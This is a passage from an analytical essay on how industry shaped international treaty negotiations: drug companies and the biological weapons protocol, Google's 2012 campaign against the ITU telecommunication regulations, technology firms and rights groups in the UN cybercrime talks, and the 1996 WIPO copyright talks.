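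The arrival of the Bush administration in January explains the timing better. Rosenberg thought the administration's real motive was an ideological belief that treaties constrain the United States without making it safe, and noted that it had also rejected the Kyoto climate treaty and opposed the treaty limiting missile defences. This explanation also has a weakness, because the Clinton administration had never overcome the resistance of its own agencies, and Mahley, who led the policy review under Bush, had been the chief negotiator under Clinton. Most likely, officials who had long doubted the protocol and wanted to protect biodefence work finally had superiors willing to drop it.

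Drug companies played a smaller part in the US rejection of the protocol than the trade press suggested, but an important one. They helped narrow the draft in the 1990s and gave the government a respectable reason to reject it. They also withheld the support that a president who wanted the protocol would have needed in the Senate, where the chemical industry's endorsement had helped win the 1997 vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

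### Europe's companies and the other opponents

Rosenberg reports that European drug and biotechnology companies, unlike American ones, helped their governments develop policies that supported the protocol, even though the companies often belonged to the same multinational groups. European governments had made an effort to involve them. In May 1998 Britain, then holding the European Union presidency, organised a meeting in Brussels to explain the draft to industry, and the European Federation of Biotechnology held another in Vienna later that month. At the Brussels meeting, Austria and Britain told the companies that individual EU countries would probably have to declare tens of sites, not hundreds.

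If companies in the same group took different positions in Washington and in Europe, their secrets alone cannot explain the American resistance. Governments probably account for much of the difference. Most European governments wanted random visits and told their companies what to expect, whereas the American government opposed random visits and had no position for three years. The chemical case also suggests that governments mattered, although chemical companies had less to fear from a stray sample.

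Even with American and industry support, the talks might have failed. Rissanen reports that more than forty delegations had welcomed the chairman's text as the basis for an agreement. But the talks needed consensus, and Rosenberg names China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan as states with serious objections. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the negotiations would have reached an impasse anyway, because some states had always wanted to weaken the convention. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* describes the hard-line non-aligned states as no keener on a protocol than the United States, whose rejection meant they did not have to reject it themselves.

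### The talks in 2026

The Ad Hoc Group collapsed soon after Mahley's speech and never finished the protocol. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, later brought together experts from drug and biotechnology companies, who proposed ways to monitor industrial sites while protecting trade secrets. CSIS hoped that the industry could become as valuable a partner as the chemical manufacturers had been. The few experts who took part could not commit the companies to anything, but their work suggests that the technical obstacles were smaller than PhRMA had claimed.

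Member states are discussing compliance again, in a working group that must report to a review conference in 2027. Its agenda covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and international cooperation. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), delegates made progress in August 2026 on a proposed body to follow science and technology, but remained divided, as in 2001, over controls on transfers of materials and equipment. They then had five negotiating days left. The group met again in Geneva on 7 December, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for stronger controls, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

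Drug companies seem to have played little public part in these talks so far. They have had less reason to, because the working group is preparing recommendations rather than rules for inspecting particular plants. If governments return to inspections, they will have to decide early whether to consult the companies, as the American delegation did with chemical manufacturers in 1978, or to announce a position and wait for them to object.

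## Google's public campaign against the 2012 telecommunication treaty

In 2012, Google asked internet users around the world to oppose new International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on calls and data that cross borders. Google had no vote on the treaty, but by appealing to the public and legislatures instead of the negotiators, it could try to make the text harder for governments to sign. The American drug companies' association, by contrast, had declined to defend its views at a public hearing on the biological weapons protocol.

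### Why states reopened the 1988 rules

The regulations belong to the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency. States adopted the earlier version in Melbourne in 1988, when most countries had a single telephone company, usually state-owned. The 1988 version set principles for connecting international calls and sharing the revenue, with the company in the caller's country normally paying the company that delivered the call. It also let operators make their own special arrangements, and internet traffic later grew under that exception.

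Competition, mobile phones and the internet soon made much of this text seem outdated. In 2006 the ITU's members resolved to hold a conference to revise it. That conference, the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12), met in Dubai from 3 to 14 December 2012. According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012), almost 1,600 delegates came from 151 states, and governments submitted 1,275 proposals.

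The ITU at first shared the drafts only with its members. In June 2012 two researchers at George Mason University launched WCITLeaks, a website where people could post the drafts anonymously. One Russian proposal would have guaranteed public access to international services, except where people used them to interfere in another state's internal affairs, undermine its security or reveal sensitive information. A government could have read that exception as permission to block a foreign newspaper. Arab states wanted a right to know which route their traffic took abroad, and several states wanted the treaty to require action against spam.

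In November Russia also proposed that all states have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinated these under a contract with the American government, and many other governments resented that arrangement.

### Who would pay whom

The main proposal on payment came from ETNO, an industry association that represents Europe's large telephone companies. ETNO argued that operators needed an adequate return on their investment in networks. It wanted its principles in the regulations because it considered the regulations the only truly global treaty on telecommunications. *Quality of service and sending-party-network-pays* (2012), a post by the Sri Lankan research group LIRNEasia, quotes the draft of 6 June 2012. Under that draft, states "shall facilitate" connections with guaranteed quality alongside the ordinary internet,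 and payment would be based, "where appropriate", on the principle that the sending party's network pays.

Telephone companies already charged each other this way. *ETNO's ITU Proposal Threatens to Raise the Cost of Innovation*, published by the Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by a trade association to which Google belonged, explains that the network where an international call begins pays the network that receives it. Internet companies mostly did not use this system. CDT, an American digital rights group, describes "settlement-free peering", in which two networks exchange traffic without paying each other or keeping detailed accounts.

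Suppose a Spanish operator has a million subscribers who each watch 30 gigabytes of YouTube video a month. Under settlement-free peering, the subscribers pay the operator for their connections, Google pays for its own network, and neither company pays the other. If the sender's network instead had to pay one euro cent per gigabyte, Google would owe the operator €300,000 a month for 30 million gigabytes. The operator would have to pay for the clicks and searches its subscribers send to Google, but if these amounted to a thousandth as much data, it would owe only €300. Google's net bill would be about €3.6 million a year, or about €360 million for 100 million such subscribers.

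The price is invented, but any rule of this kind would move money from companies that send a lot of video to companies that deliver it. The trade publication eWeek noted during the campaign that tighter regulation could directly affect Google's revenue.

The telephone comparison is also flawed because a caller both starts the call and pays for it, whereas a YouTube viewer starts the exchange and Google would pay for answering the request. Subscribers had already paid operators to deliver whatever they requested, even if, as operators could reply, Google earns advertising money from the video and fills their networks with it.

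Google had a commercial interest in opposing the proposal, but its free-expression argument also had substance. A large company could pay the fees or bargain them down, but a small news site might find it cheaper to stop serving readers in countries with high charges. BEREC (2012), the body of European telecommunication regulators, warned in November that the proposal could disrupt access to content and widen the digital divide. It wanted to leave charges to commercial negotiation and thought a charging method did not belong in a treaty that states revised every 25 years. ETNO also wanted a role for commercial negotiation, so its proposal was milder than a fixed tariff, but it would still have given operators a treaty principle to cite when they asked for money.

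### The campaign

Google took its case to Congress months before it began its public campaign. Vint Cerf, a Google vice president who had helped design the internet's basic protocols in the 1970s, testified at a House hearing on the treaty in May 2012. In August the House voted 414 to 0 for a resolution urging American officials to promote an internet free from government control. The Senate passed its own version unanimously in September, and the House passed that version 397 to 0 on 5 December, while the delegates were meeting in Dubai. The resolution did not bind the negotiators, but it showed other governments that the Senate was very unlikely to approve a treaty that extended to the internet.

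Google's public campaign began in November with a "Take Action" page. CircleID's *Google Says ITU Is the Wrong Place to Make Future Internet Decisions* (2012) quotes the page's main complaints: only governments had a voice at the ITU, some of them did not support a free internet, and the conference and the proposals were confidential. Google also warned on the page that services might have to pay new tolls to reach people across borders. Cerf's *Keep the Internet free and open* (2012), a post published on the eve of the conference, left out the tolls and concentrated on censorship. He wrote that some proposals could allow governments to justify censoring legitimate speech or even to cut off internet access.

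Google asked people to sign a petition, use a hashtag and upload videos, and it displayed supporters on an interactive map. Cerf counted more than 1,000 organisations from over 160 countries that had spoken up. More than three million people had signed the petition by the end of the conference, according to The Sociable, a technology news site. Signing took little effort, and probably few signatories had read the drafts, so the total is better evidence of Google's reach than of public opinion on particular clauses.

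Other groups ran their own petitions. OpenMedia's *Broad network of groups delivers over 1 million signatures to ITU delegates* (2012) lists the campaign organisation Avaaz, the International Trade Union Confederation, CDT and others among the groups that asked delegations not to sign. Google provided some of CDT's funding, but the trade unions had no obvious interest in YouTube's costs. Their involvement suggests that concern about free expression extended well beyond the technology companies.

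Google also had staff at the conference, as part of the American delegation. Terry Kramer, a former Vodafone executive, led the delegation of more than 100 people, which included staff from other technology and telephone companies and some people from civil society groups. Companies had no vote, as the campaign stated, but Google could advise the American government, which had one.

### How the claims compare with the treaty

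Cerf's warning about censorship fitted some of the leaked proposals, especially Russia's, but the treaty that states adopted was much weaker. In ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), the article on security requires states only to "endeavour" to keep networks secure and robust. The article on spam ("unsolicited bulk electronic communications") uses the even softer "should endeavour". A new clause excludes the content of communications from the regulations, and the preamble commits states to apply them in line with their human rights obligations. The treaty omits both the sender-pays rule and Russia's plan for managing names and addresses.

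The critics still had a case, because a network often has to examine a message to decide whether it is spam, and a government could use the article to justify the same filtering for political material. The clause on content makes that reading difficult, but a censor could disregard it. The definition of telecommunication, unchanged since 1988, covers signals "of any nature" sent by wire, radio or other means. According to Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)*, some therefore thought the rules applied to the internet, even though the binding articles never mention it.

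A resolution attached to the treaty does mention the internet. It invites states to discuss internet policy at the ITU and repeats an earlier UN statement that all governments should have an equal role in governing the internet. The resolution is not binding, but the United States had insisted that the conference was not about the internet.

Before the conference, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 was more careful than Google. It urged states to keep the words "internet" and "ICTs" (information and communication technologies) out of the regulations, but it also listed reasons to doubt that the ITU was about to take over the internet. According to Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT*, even Kramer admitted that there was a big gap between the treaty's possible and likely consequences.

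### Who signed, and who refused

Of the 144 delegations with voting rights, 89 signed and 55 did not. The 55 included the United States, the members of the European Union, Australia, Japan and India. Cerf pointed out that some of the 55 wanted more time to review the text and had not rejected it outright. Kramer said that the United States could not sign the text in its current form, and eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* attributes this to wording added late that would extend the regulations to the internet. DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reports a related objection that the rules would encourage censorship.

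Russia, China and most of the Arab and African states present signed the treaty. They wanted governments to have more say over the internet. Many developing countries also wanted a clause recognising every state's right of access to international telecommunication services, because American sanctions had cut some countries off from online services. Delegates adopted that clause by 77 votes to 33 on the second-to-last evening. The ITU also lists Brazil, South Korea, Ghana and Jamaica as signatories, so the split was not simply between democracies and dictatorships.

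### How much the campaign mattered

The timing suggests that the petition did not have a large effect. Diplo (2012) reports that by October 2012 the sender-pays plan already faced strong opposition from leading American internet companies, the American government and Verizon, an American network operator like those ETNO represented in Europe. In the same month, the postal and telecommunication authorities of 47 European countries settled their joint position for Dubai. Ermert (2012), in *European Telecom Operators Proposals Run Aground at WCIT*, cites a source close to those talks who said the authorities had left out ETNO's plan. Most of these countries had agreed earlier to keep the treaty narrow. The operators had therefore lost their own governments' support about a month before Google opened its petition.

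Most of the votes in Congress also came before the petition. Google's lobbying in the spring may have helped secure them, but few members would have supported a proposal to give Russia and China more say over the internet anyway. Unanimous votes are weak evidence that lobbying worked, since they suggest that few members needed persuading.

The petition had more room to influence undecided countries, but there is little sign that it changed any government's vote. American negotiators had spent two weeks softening the articles on security and spam, and might have accepted the result if the resolution and the access clause had not been added. Governments may have found it harder to accept a mild compromise after millions of people had heard that the conference threatened the internet. If so, the campaign helped turn a weak agreement into an open split. Google welcomed the split, and Cerf wrote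 that the company stood with the countries that refused to sign.

Industry's clearest success was the defeat of the sender-pays proposal, in which one group of companies prevailed over another. Both sides had technical knowledge and governments could compare their claims, but the public heard mainly from one side.

### The ITU's reply and the regulations since 2012

Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's secretary-general, replied that the agency did not want to control the internet and that the conference would decide by consensus. The ITU added that existing treaties already protected freedom of expression, and that governments could consult anyone they liked or include outsiders in their delegations. It had published the main draft in July, after the leaks, and broadcast the plenary sessions online.

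This answered part of Google's complaint about secrecy, though many of the proposals stayed restricted and much of the bargaining took place in closed groups. Delegates also voted on the access clause despite the promise of consensus. The ITU's argument about censorship was stronger. Its constitution had long allowed states to cut off communications they considered dangerous to their security or contrary to their laws, so governments did not need the Dubai treaty to block websites.

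BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012) predicted little practical effect on carriers or consumers, and that seems to have been right. The new regulations took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted them, while others remained under the 1988 version. Three expert groups have since discussed how to handle the two versions. The last group finished in January 2026, and ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records no agreement even on whether the regulations still matter. A survey of operators in one region found none that used the regulations, while a survey in another region found operators that cited them in commercial contracts.

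The group listed four options: suspend the discussion, suspend it until states agree on how to proceed, set up another expert group, or hold a new conference that could revise or abolish the regulations. The RCC, a regional body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, wants a new conference, and the Russian operators Rostelecom and MegaFon joined it in a paper on the next steps. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports open technical standards, opposes the idea. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned that a new conference could revive the split of 2012 and still argued against sender-pays proposals.

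The question went to the ITU's main policy conference, held in Doha in November 2026. Two days before the conference opened, African states submitted a proposal to change the review process, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, wrote during the conference that open battles over internet governance seemed to be fading, and gave much of the credit to the American government's decision to let its contract with ICANN expire in 2016. Alexander had managed that change as an American official and so had some reason to rate it highly. The conference closed on 27 November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU's closing announcement left out what states had decided about the regulations, and that only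 authorised users could open the provisional text.

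## The alliance of technology firms and rights groups in the UN cybercrime talks

Technology companies and human rights groups often disagree about privacy, but they asked for many of the same changes to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which states negotiated between 2022 and 2024. Google and rights groups had both opposed the 2012 telecommunication treaty, but Google campaigned against it mainly in public. In the cybercrime talks, companies and rights groups worked inside the conference building and proposed wording article by article.

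### The Budapest Convention and the Russian alternative

An older treaty, the Budapest Convention, already covered much of the subject. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, completed it in 2001. The convention focuses on offences such as breaking into computer systems, intercepting private data, fraud and forgery, according to the American research institute FDD (2025). It also requires members to give their police the power to collect electronic evidence. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports 82 members, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria.

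Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it, because its representatives believed that one article infringed Russian sovereignty. In October 2017 it presented its own draft treaty to the UN. China and India had also stayed out of the Budapest Convention, and *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) reports that many developing countries regarded it as a European text that did not represent them. In December 2019 the General Assembly approved a proposal by Russia and 17 co-sponsors for a committee to write a global treaty, as Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* records. Only a minority of UN members voted for the proposal.

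The Assembly settled the committee's procedure in May 2021. The committee could vote if consensus failed. It planned six two-week sessions for 2022 and 2023, divided between New York and Vienna, but needed a seventh, which opened in January 2024, broke off without agreement in February and resumed that summer.

Earlier UN talks on organised crime and corruption had been largely closed to companies and rights groups. In the cybercrime talks, the UN circulated their papers, and their representatives could address the sessions and approach delegates in the corridors. Organisations without consultative status had to apply, and states could object to them, as in the cyber working group. Microsoft attended in its own name and belonged to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, the industry coalition that the working group had excluded. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and Privacy International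 were among the rights groups that took part.

### What the companies had at stake

A cloud company may have to break one country's law to obey another's if police order it to hand over a customer's emails and the country where it stores them forbids this. In its January 2024 submission, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2024) asked for a right to challenge such orders and for protection from liability when a company complied in good faith. It also asked for a rule that a country could not claim jurisdiction over a company merely because people there could use its website.

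Badly written requests also cost money. Nick Ashton-Hart, who led the Accord's delegation, gave an example in the podcast interview *Nick Ashton-Hart on the UN Cybercrime Convention* (Lostri, Ashton-Hart and Patja, 2024). Police forces new to this work may ask for a person's entire inbox when they should specify dates or correspondents, and company lawyers then have to contest the request. The Accord wanted police to go first to whoever controlled the data, such as a ministry that rents storage for its email, rather than to the cloud company that hosts it.

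That proposal would also have protected the companies' business. Foreign governments and firms are less likely to buy storage from a company that might secretly give their files to another country's police.

Rights groups had less reason to care about some of these demands. A liability exemption, for example, would protect a company that handed over a dissident's messages in good faith, but not the dissident. But the Cybersecurity Tech Accord also took up points with little commercial value to its members. In a press release on a late draft, it repeated a warning from the UN human rights office that the treaty could let states prosecute children for taking naked pictures of themselves.

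### Which crimes the treaty covers

The negotiating text of January 2023 kept almost every crime that any state had proposed, according to GI-TOC, which researches organised crime. The chair's first full draft, the United Nations' *Draft text of the convention* (2023), was much narrower. It applied to the offences in eleven articles, including illegal access, fraud and money laundering. But a second paragraph extended it to electronic evidence "as provided for in the relevant articles", so the list of offences did not fully limit its scope.

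The Accord told the August 2023 session that this draft was "a good basis" but needed significant changes. By January 2024, it said it had called the same draft unfit for purpose without extensive modification. Meanwhile, the next version had removed several references to the eleven articles. Microsoft and the Accord wanted to restore those references and limit police powers and international cooperation to the listed offences. Rights groups had a similar objection, that governments could use the broad scope to pursue speech.

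The final text, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), still defines offences in eleven articles, but it also requires states to cooperate in sharing electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Techdirt (2025), a technology news site, points out that criticising the king of Thailand can bring fifteen years in prison. Thai police could therefore use the treaty to ask another country for evidence about a Facebook post.

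Techdirt overstates the problem when it calls the safeguards against this practically non-existent. The other country may refuse if the post would be legal under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to think that the purpose is to punish someone's political opinions. But refusal is optional, and a government with similar laws would probably help. The Budapest Convention has no four-year threshold for sharing electronic evidence, so its clause is broader in this respect than the one the companies opposed. They still preferred the older treaty because they trusted its members.

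### Security researchers

Some security researchers break into systems without permission to find flaws, which they then report to the manufacturer. The 2023 draft required states to outlaw intentional access "without right", and let each state decide whether the offence also required dishonest intent. A researcher who meant no harm could therefore be committing a crime in one country but not in another.

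In its mid-2024 submission, *Cybercrime Convention Negotiations*, Microsoft asked for a criminal-intent requirement in every offence. The Accord also wanted an explicit exemption for good-faith research. Rights groups wanted protection for journalists and whistleblowers too, and the Accord supported this.

The final article on illegal access is almost the same as in 2023, and requiring "dishonest or criminal intent" is still optional for states. A separate article on prevention says states' measures may include "recognizing the contributions" of security researchers, within the limits of national law. Microsoft had warned that such a clause would not affect how courts read the criminal articles, and it seems to have been right. CyberScoop, a trade publication, expects the treaty to have the greatest effect in countries that have few computer crime laws and may copy its wording into new ones.

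### Interception and secrecy

Microsoft and the Accord asked negotiators to delete two articles on real-time surveillance. One covers traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when, and the other covers the content of messages. Rights groups also opposed broad surveillance powers and wanted a judge to approve surveillance in advance. Microsoft noted that the mid-2024 draft had made the articles optional, but said this still left room for abuse.

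The final text requires every member to create both powers, but members need only "endeavour" to use them on one another's behalf. It limits the interception of content to serious offences, which each country chooses for itself. Police can compel a company to help only "within its existing technical capability", which should spare companies from having to build new surveillance tools. The Budapest Convention also requires real-time interception powers, so the companies were asking negotiators to remove something that most Western governments had already accepted.

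The Accord said the January 2024 draft also allowed governments to keep data requests secret indefinitely. It asked that companies be allowed to tell customers about a request once doing so would no longer harm an investigation, and to publish yearly totals of requests. Microsoft wanted governments to notify in advance any third country whose residents or data were involved, which would have helped governments more directly than individuals.

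The final treaty contains none of these rights to notice. It requires companies to keep interception confidential, with no time limit. It also lets a government requesting evidence require confidentiality from the government receiving the request. It does not forbid national laws that allow later disclosure.

The treaty leaves most safeguards on these powers to national law, which must respect human rights obligations and the principle of proportionality. Court review is required only "as appropriate". Under the final text, the safeguards also apply when police use the powers to answer a foreign request, although Ashton-Hart complained that they do not apply to international cooperation at all. But a country with weak courts can still formally meet the requirement.

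### Data and experts in other countries

The companies' clearest success concerned data stored abroad. Under the January 2024 draft, one government could have asked another for whatever data a cloud or internet company based in the second country held or controlled. A company with an office there might have had to hand over files from a server in a third country without that country's government knowing. The Accord asked for this wording to be deleted, and the final articles on stored data refer instead to systems located in the territory of the government that receives the request.

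Despite this protection, the conflict between national laws that worried the companies can still arise. Another article lets police order a person in their territory to submit data that the person controls, without specifying where the data must be. It also lets them order a company that offers services in their country to identify its subscribers.

Article 28(4) caused the most alarm. It lets police order anyone who knows how a computer system works to provide the information police need to search it. The Accord said that everyone outside government had asked for the provision to be deleted. Ashton-Hart described a scenario in which local police force an engineer on holiday to open their employer's systems in another country.

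The article stayed in the treaty, but its text does not support that example well. It covers only searches of systems and data in the country's own territory, and the person need only provide what is "reasonable". The article could still expose a foreign company's local data centre, and a government willing to abuse it might ignore the territorial limit.

### Why Microsoft preferred no treaty

Before the last session, Microsoft wrote that "no outcome is better than a bad outcome" and that it could not support states signing or ratifying the draft. It could take this position because the alternative was the Budapest Convention, which then had 75 members and which 18 more countries had been invited to join. Microsoft argued that more countries should join it. The company also feared that a weaker UN text might undermine the older treaty's safeguards and let governments appear to respect human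 rights without having to do so.

Microsoft also objected to plans for a supplementary protocol that could add more crimes. It saw these plans as a sign that governments had failed to agree on the scope of the first treaty. In January 2024, however, the Accord, which included Microsoft, proposed a short treaty limited to the listed offences, with protocols on other subjects later. The aim was to let governments claim a success without accepting the disputed powers.

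Ashton-Hart recalled that industry and rights groups had both made a blunter argument to delegates. Private companies held all the data police wanted, they argued, so governments should not expect much cooperation under a treaty those companies considered harmful. This was close to a threat, but it was also a fair prediction, because companies can contest requests in court and lobby against ratification.

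### What developing countries wanted

The existing arrangements were much less satisfactory for countries outside the Budapest Convention. Their police might trace an online fraud to an American email account and then get no useful answer. Ashton-Hart accepted that many developing countries did not get the help they wanted on genuine crimes, and that they were most interested in data held in the United States and the European Union.

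The treaty offers them a 24-hour network of contacts, a legal basis for requests and help with training. Many also lack the necessary police powers in their own law, and Propp and Kennedy-Mayo expect the treaty to prompt new legislation. *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (Agusman and Rosandry, 2026) urges the government to ratify before cross-border criminal networks outpace the law.

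The companies answered that these countries could join the Budapest Convention sooner and get more training. Detectives would need training under either treaty to learn how to write a narrow request. But countries need an invitation to join the Budapest Convention, and many did not want to adopt rules they had not helped write.

The Council of Europe's cybercrime division also supported the UN text, calling it a narrow criminal justice treaty, largely consistent with the Council's own Budapest Convention, with the minimum safeguards needed for cooperation. The division had no obvious reason to praise a rival treaty, although the UN text borrowed heavily from the Budapest Convention.

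### What the coalition changed

The committee adopted the treaty by consensus on 8 August 2024, after rejecting Iran's attempts to remove human rights safeguards. The final text clearly contains only one of the changes that Microsoft had called the minimum. It uses the term "cybercrime", where earlier drafts had offered "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes" as an alternative.

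The coalition probably achieved more at earlier stages. The UN human rights office's *Submission of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2023) says that the first full draft included several suggestions from rights groups and others. Ashton-Hart also partly credits the united opposition for the failure to finish the talks in February 2024. Ashton-Hart is an interested party, but the account is plausible because some governments' legal advisers were also asking for more time. The delay gave the chair time to add safeguards, some of which Canada and New Zealand had proposed.

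The coalition has a weaker claim to credit for keeping out Russia's long list of speech crimes, which never had majority support. Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime* credits outside groups with making the text more balanced but attributes the outcome largely to democratic governments. The final votes showed only that most states would not delete the existing protections, though Ashton-Hart believed they revealed a large majority for much stronger ones.

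Companies and rights groups were more convincing together than apart. Delegates could suspect Microsoft of protecting its business and rights groups of underestimating the needs of the police, but neither suspicion explained why both wanted Article 28(4) deleted. Their agreement still could not outweigh the interests of law enforcement. Governments gave way on general statements about rights and on data stored in other countries, where their own sovereignty was at risk, but they kept nearly all the powers that police wanted.

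### Signatures and the next protocol

Before the General Assembly voted, opponents asked democratic governments to reject the treaty. Their efforts included a joint letter from industry groups and another from Democratic senators, according to CEPA, a research institute in Washington. The Assembly nevertheless adopted the treaty on 24 December 2024, and 71 states and the European Union signed it in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. Technology companies largely stayed away from the ceremony because they felt the text did not sufficiently reflect their views.

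Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that the treaty had 96 signatories by 4 December 2026, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom but not the United States. Only three had ratified it, most recently Vietnam in April 2026, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Russia planned to send the treaty to its parliament, with reservations, by the end of the year.

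The missing American signature matters most to the developing countries, because American companies hold so much of the data. The companies' opposition may have made Senate ratification less likely. But the Trump administration distrusts multilateral agreements anyway, and after the ceremony the State Department said only that it was still reviewing the treaty.

The companies and rights groups may also lose some of their access. In January 2026, states failed to agree on how outside groups could take part in the conference that will oversee the treaty. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe disputes over how long accreditation should last, when observers may speak and whether they may refer to particular countries.

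States will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating the protocol that Microsoft opposed. Russia has proposed offences involving extremism and historical content. China wants to outlaw the deliberate spread of false information made with AI. It also wants to make advertising, payment and technical support companies potentially liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence of a gap in existing law before states add anything.

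## Rival industries at the 1996 internet copyright talks

At the December 1996 talks on internet copyright, film studios, record companies and publishers asked governments for strong new rights. Telephone companies, internet providers and makers of recording devices warned that some of those rights would make it risky to run a network or sell a video recorder. Libraries and many scholars sided with these companies, much as rights groups later sided with technology companies in the cybercrime talks.

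The talks took place in Geneva at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, trademarks and copyright. They produced two treaties on 20 December. The WIPO Copyright Treaty covers authors' works and adds to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which states had last revised in 1971. The WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty covers performers and record producers. Both give rights holders control over putting their work online, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Controversial database copyright treaty rejected* (1997) explains. Almost nobody opposed that principle, but the industries fought over what else the treaties should contain.

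### A programme stalled in Congress

Much of the disputed material came from Washington. In September 1995 a Clinton administration working group chaired by Bruce Lehman, the head of the American patent office, published a white paper on copyright and digital networks. The paper argued that existing law already treated a temporary copy in a computer's memory as a reproduction, which needs the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies. It opposed any exemption for internet providers whose customers infringed copyright, and it proposed a ban on devices that defeat copy protection.

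In *The Copyright Grab*, law professor Samuelson called the plan a "wholesale giveaway" to the administration's supporters in the copyright industry. She warned that it would end readers' freedom to browse or share digital works and force providers to search their customers' files. The Association of College & Research Libraries reported a similar complaint from the American Library Association, which objected to an exclusively commercial approach.

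Bills based on the white paper went to both houses of Congress in 1995 but stalled the next year, largely because telephone companies and online services wanted limits on their liability that the copyright industries would not accept. Meanwhile the administration had put the same subjects on WIPO's agenda. Jaszi, another law professor, had helped to organise the opposition to the bills. Before the conference, he objected in *Summary of International Copyright and IP Activities* that the United States was pressing for early agreement on questions that Congress had not settled and that still deeply divided the American copyright community.

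A treaty could help the administration because members of Congress who had refused to ban certain devices would then have to decide whether the United States should break or stay out of an agreement that its own negotiators had requested. Samuelson called this "an end run around Congress" (New York Times, 1996). The Senate still had to approve the treaties, though, and both houses had to pass any new law. Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, was already cautious about ratification.

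The administration also had a legitimate reason to go to Geneva. A server in one country can supply films to viewers in a hundred others, so an American law alone would do little for American studios. Not all the ideas were American, since the European Community had also proposed that the treaty count temporary storage as reproduction. Critics objected to the timing, because American negotiators were presenting other countries with one side of a debate that was still unresolved in the United States.

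### The coalitions

The copyright industries had the simpler case. A tape copied from another tape sounds worse than the original, but a digital copy is identical and costs almost nothing to send. The industries wanted rights broad enough to cover every copy, and they wanted to be able to sue companies with money as well as individual users.

Their opponents had less in common. Carriers cared about liability, device makers about the proposed ban on circumvention tools, and libraries about keeping the exceptions that let them copy and lend. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members ranged from equipment makers to telephone companies, helped found three coalitions to unite these interests, two in the United States and one in Europe. One of them, the Digital Future Coalition, also included library groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In 2012, a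 blog run by the CCIA published arguments against the European telephone companies' plan to charge internet companies for traffic.

Governments helped both sides gain admission to the talks. According to WIPO's *Summary Minutes, Plenary* (1997), Spain asked the opening session to admit a federation of 24 actors' and performers' organisations, and Chile supported the request. Lehman, who led the American delegation, then proposed the United States Telephone Association, with support from Canada. The conference admitted both groups. The association's members opposed much of the white paper, but the American delegation needed a treaty that the Senate would accept, and the telephone companies had many supporters there.

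### Temporary copies in computer memory

In 1993 an American appeals court ruled that a repair company made a copy of a program just by switching on a customer's computer, which loaded the program into memory. WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Certain Questions* (1996), the draft that the Finnish official Jukka Liedes prepared for the conference, would have written a similar rule into international law. Article 7 extended the author's right to cover all reproduction, "whether permanent or temporary".

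Networks constantly make temporary copies. Suppose a newspaper article takes up 15 kilobytes. The server splits it into about ten packets, and each packet passes through perhaps twelve routers to reach the reader. Every router stores the packet for an instant and sends on a copy, so together the routers make about 120 copies of fragments of the article. A court might consider a single fragment too small to infringe copyright, but the reader's computer also makes a complete copy to show the page, and the internet provider may keep another so that the next reader gets the article faster.

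The draft let states exempt copies that were transient or served only to make a work perceptible, but carriers had two objections. The exemption was optional, so a company whose cables crossed ten countries might be protected in six of them. It also applied only if the underlying use was authorised or lawful. If a customer sent a pirated song, the carrier's copies of it would not be exempt, and the carrier had no practical way to know which packets contained pirated songs.

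WIPO's *Partly Consolidated Text of Treaty N° 1* (1996), dated 12 December, still contained the article late in the conference. Some delegations wanted to narrow it and others wanted to delete it. No version attracted enough support, so the conference dropped it. In its place, delegates adopted a statement, published by WIPO (1996), that the existing reproduction right and its exceptions "fully apply in the digital environment". A second sentence, which passed only by a majority vote, adds that storing a work in digital form in an electronic medium is a reproduction, but "storing" was left undefined.

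Delegates had not agreed to exempt temporary copies from copyright, although CCIA announced that they had "realized" such copies should not infringe. The copyright industries could still argue, and did, that a program held in memory is stored in an electronic medium. The carriers and computer companies had, however, kept a worldwide rule against temporary copies out of the treaty, which left each country to decide for itself. The European Union addressed the question in a 2001 directive, which counts temporary copies as reproductions but requires every member state to exempt transient ones that are an essential part of a technical process and have no independent economic value.

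### Why delegates believed the carriers

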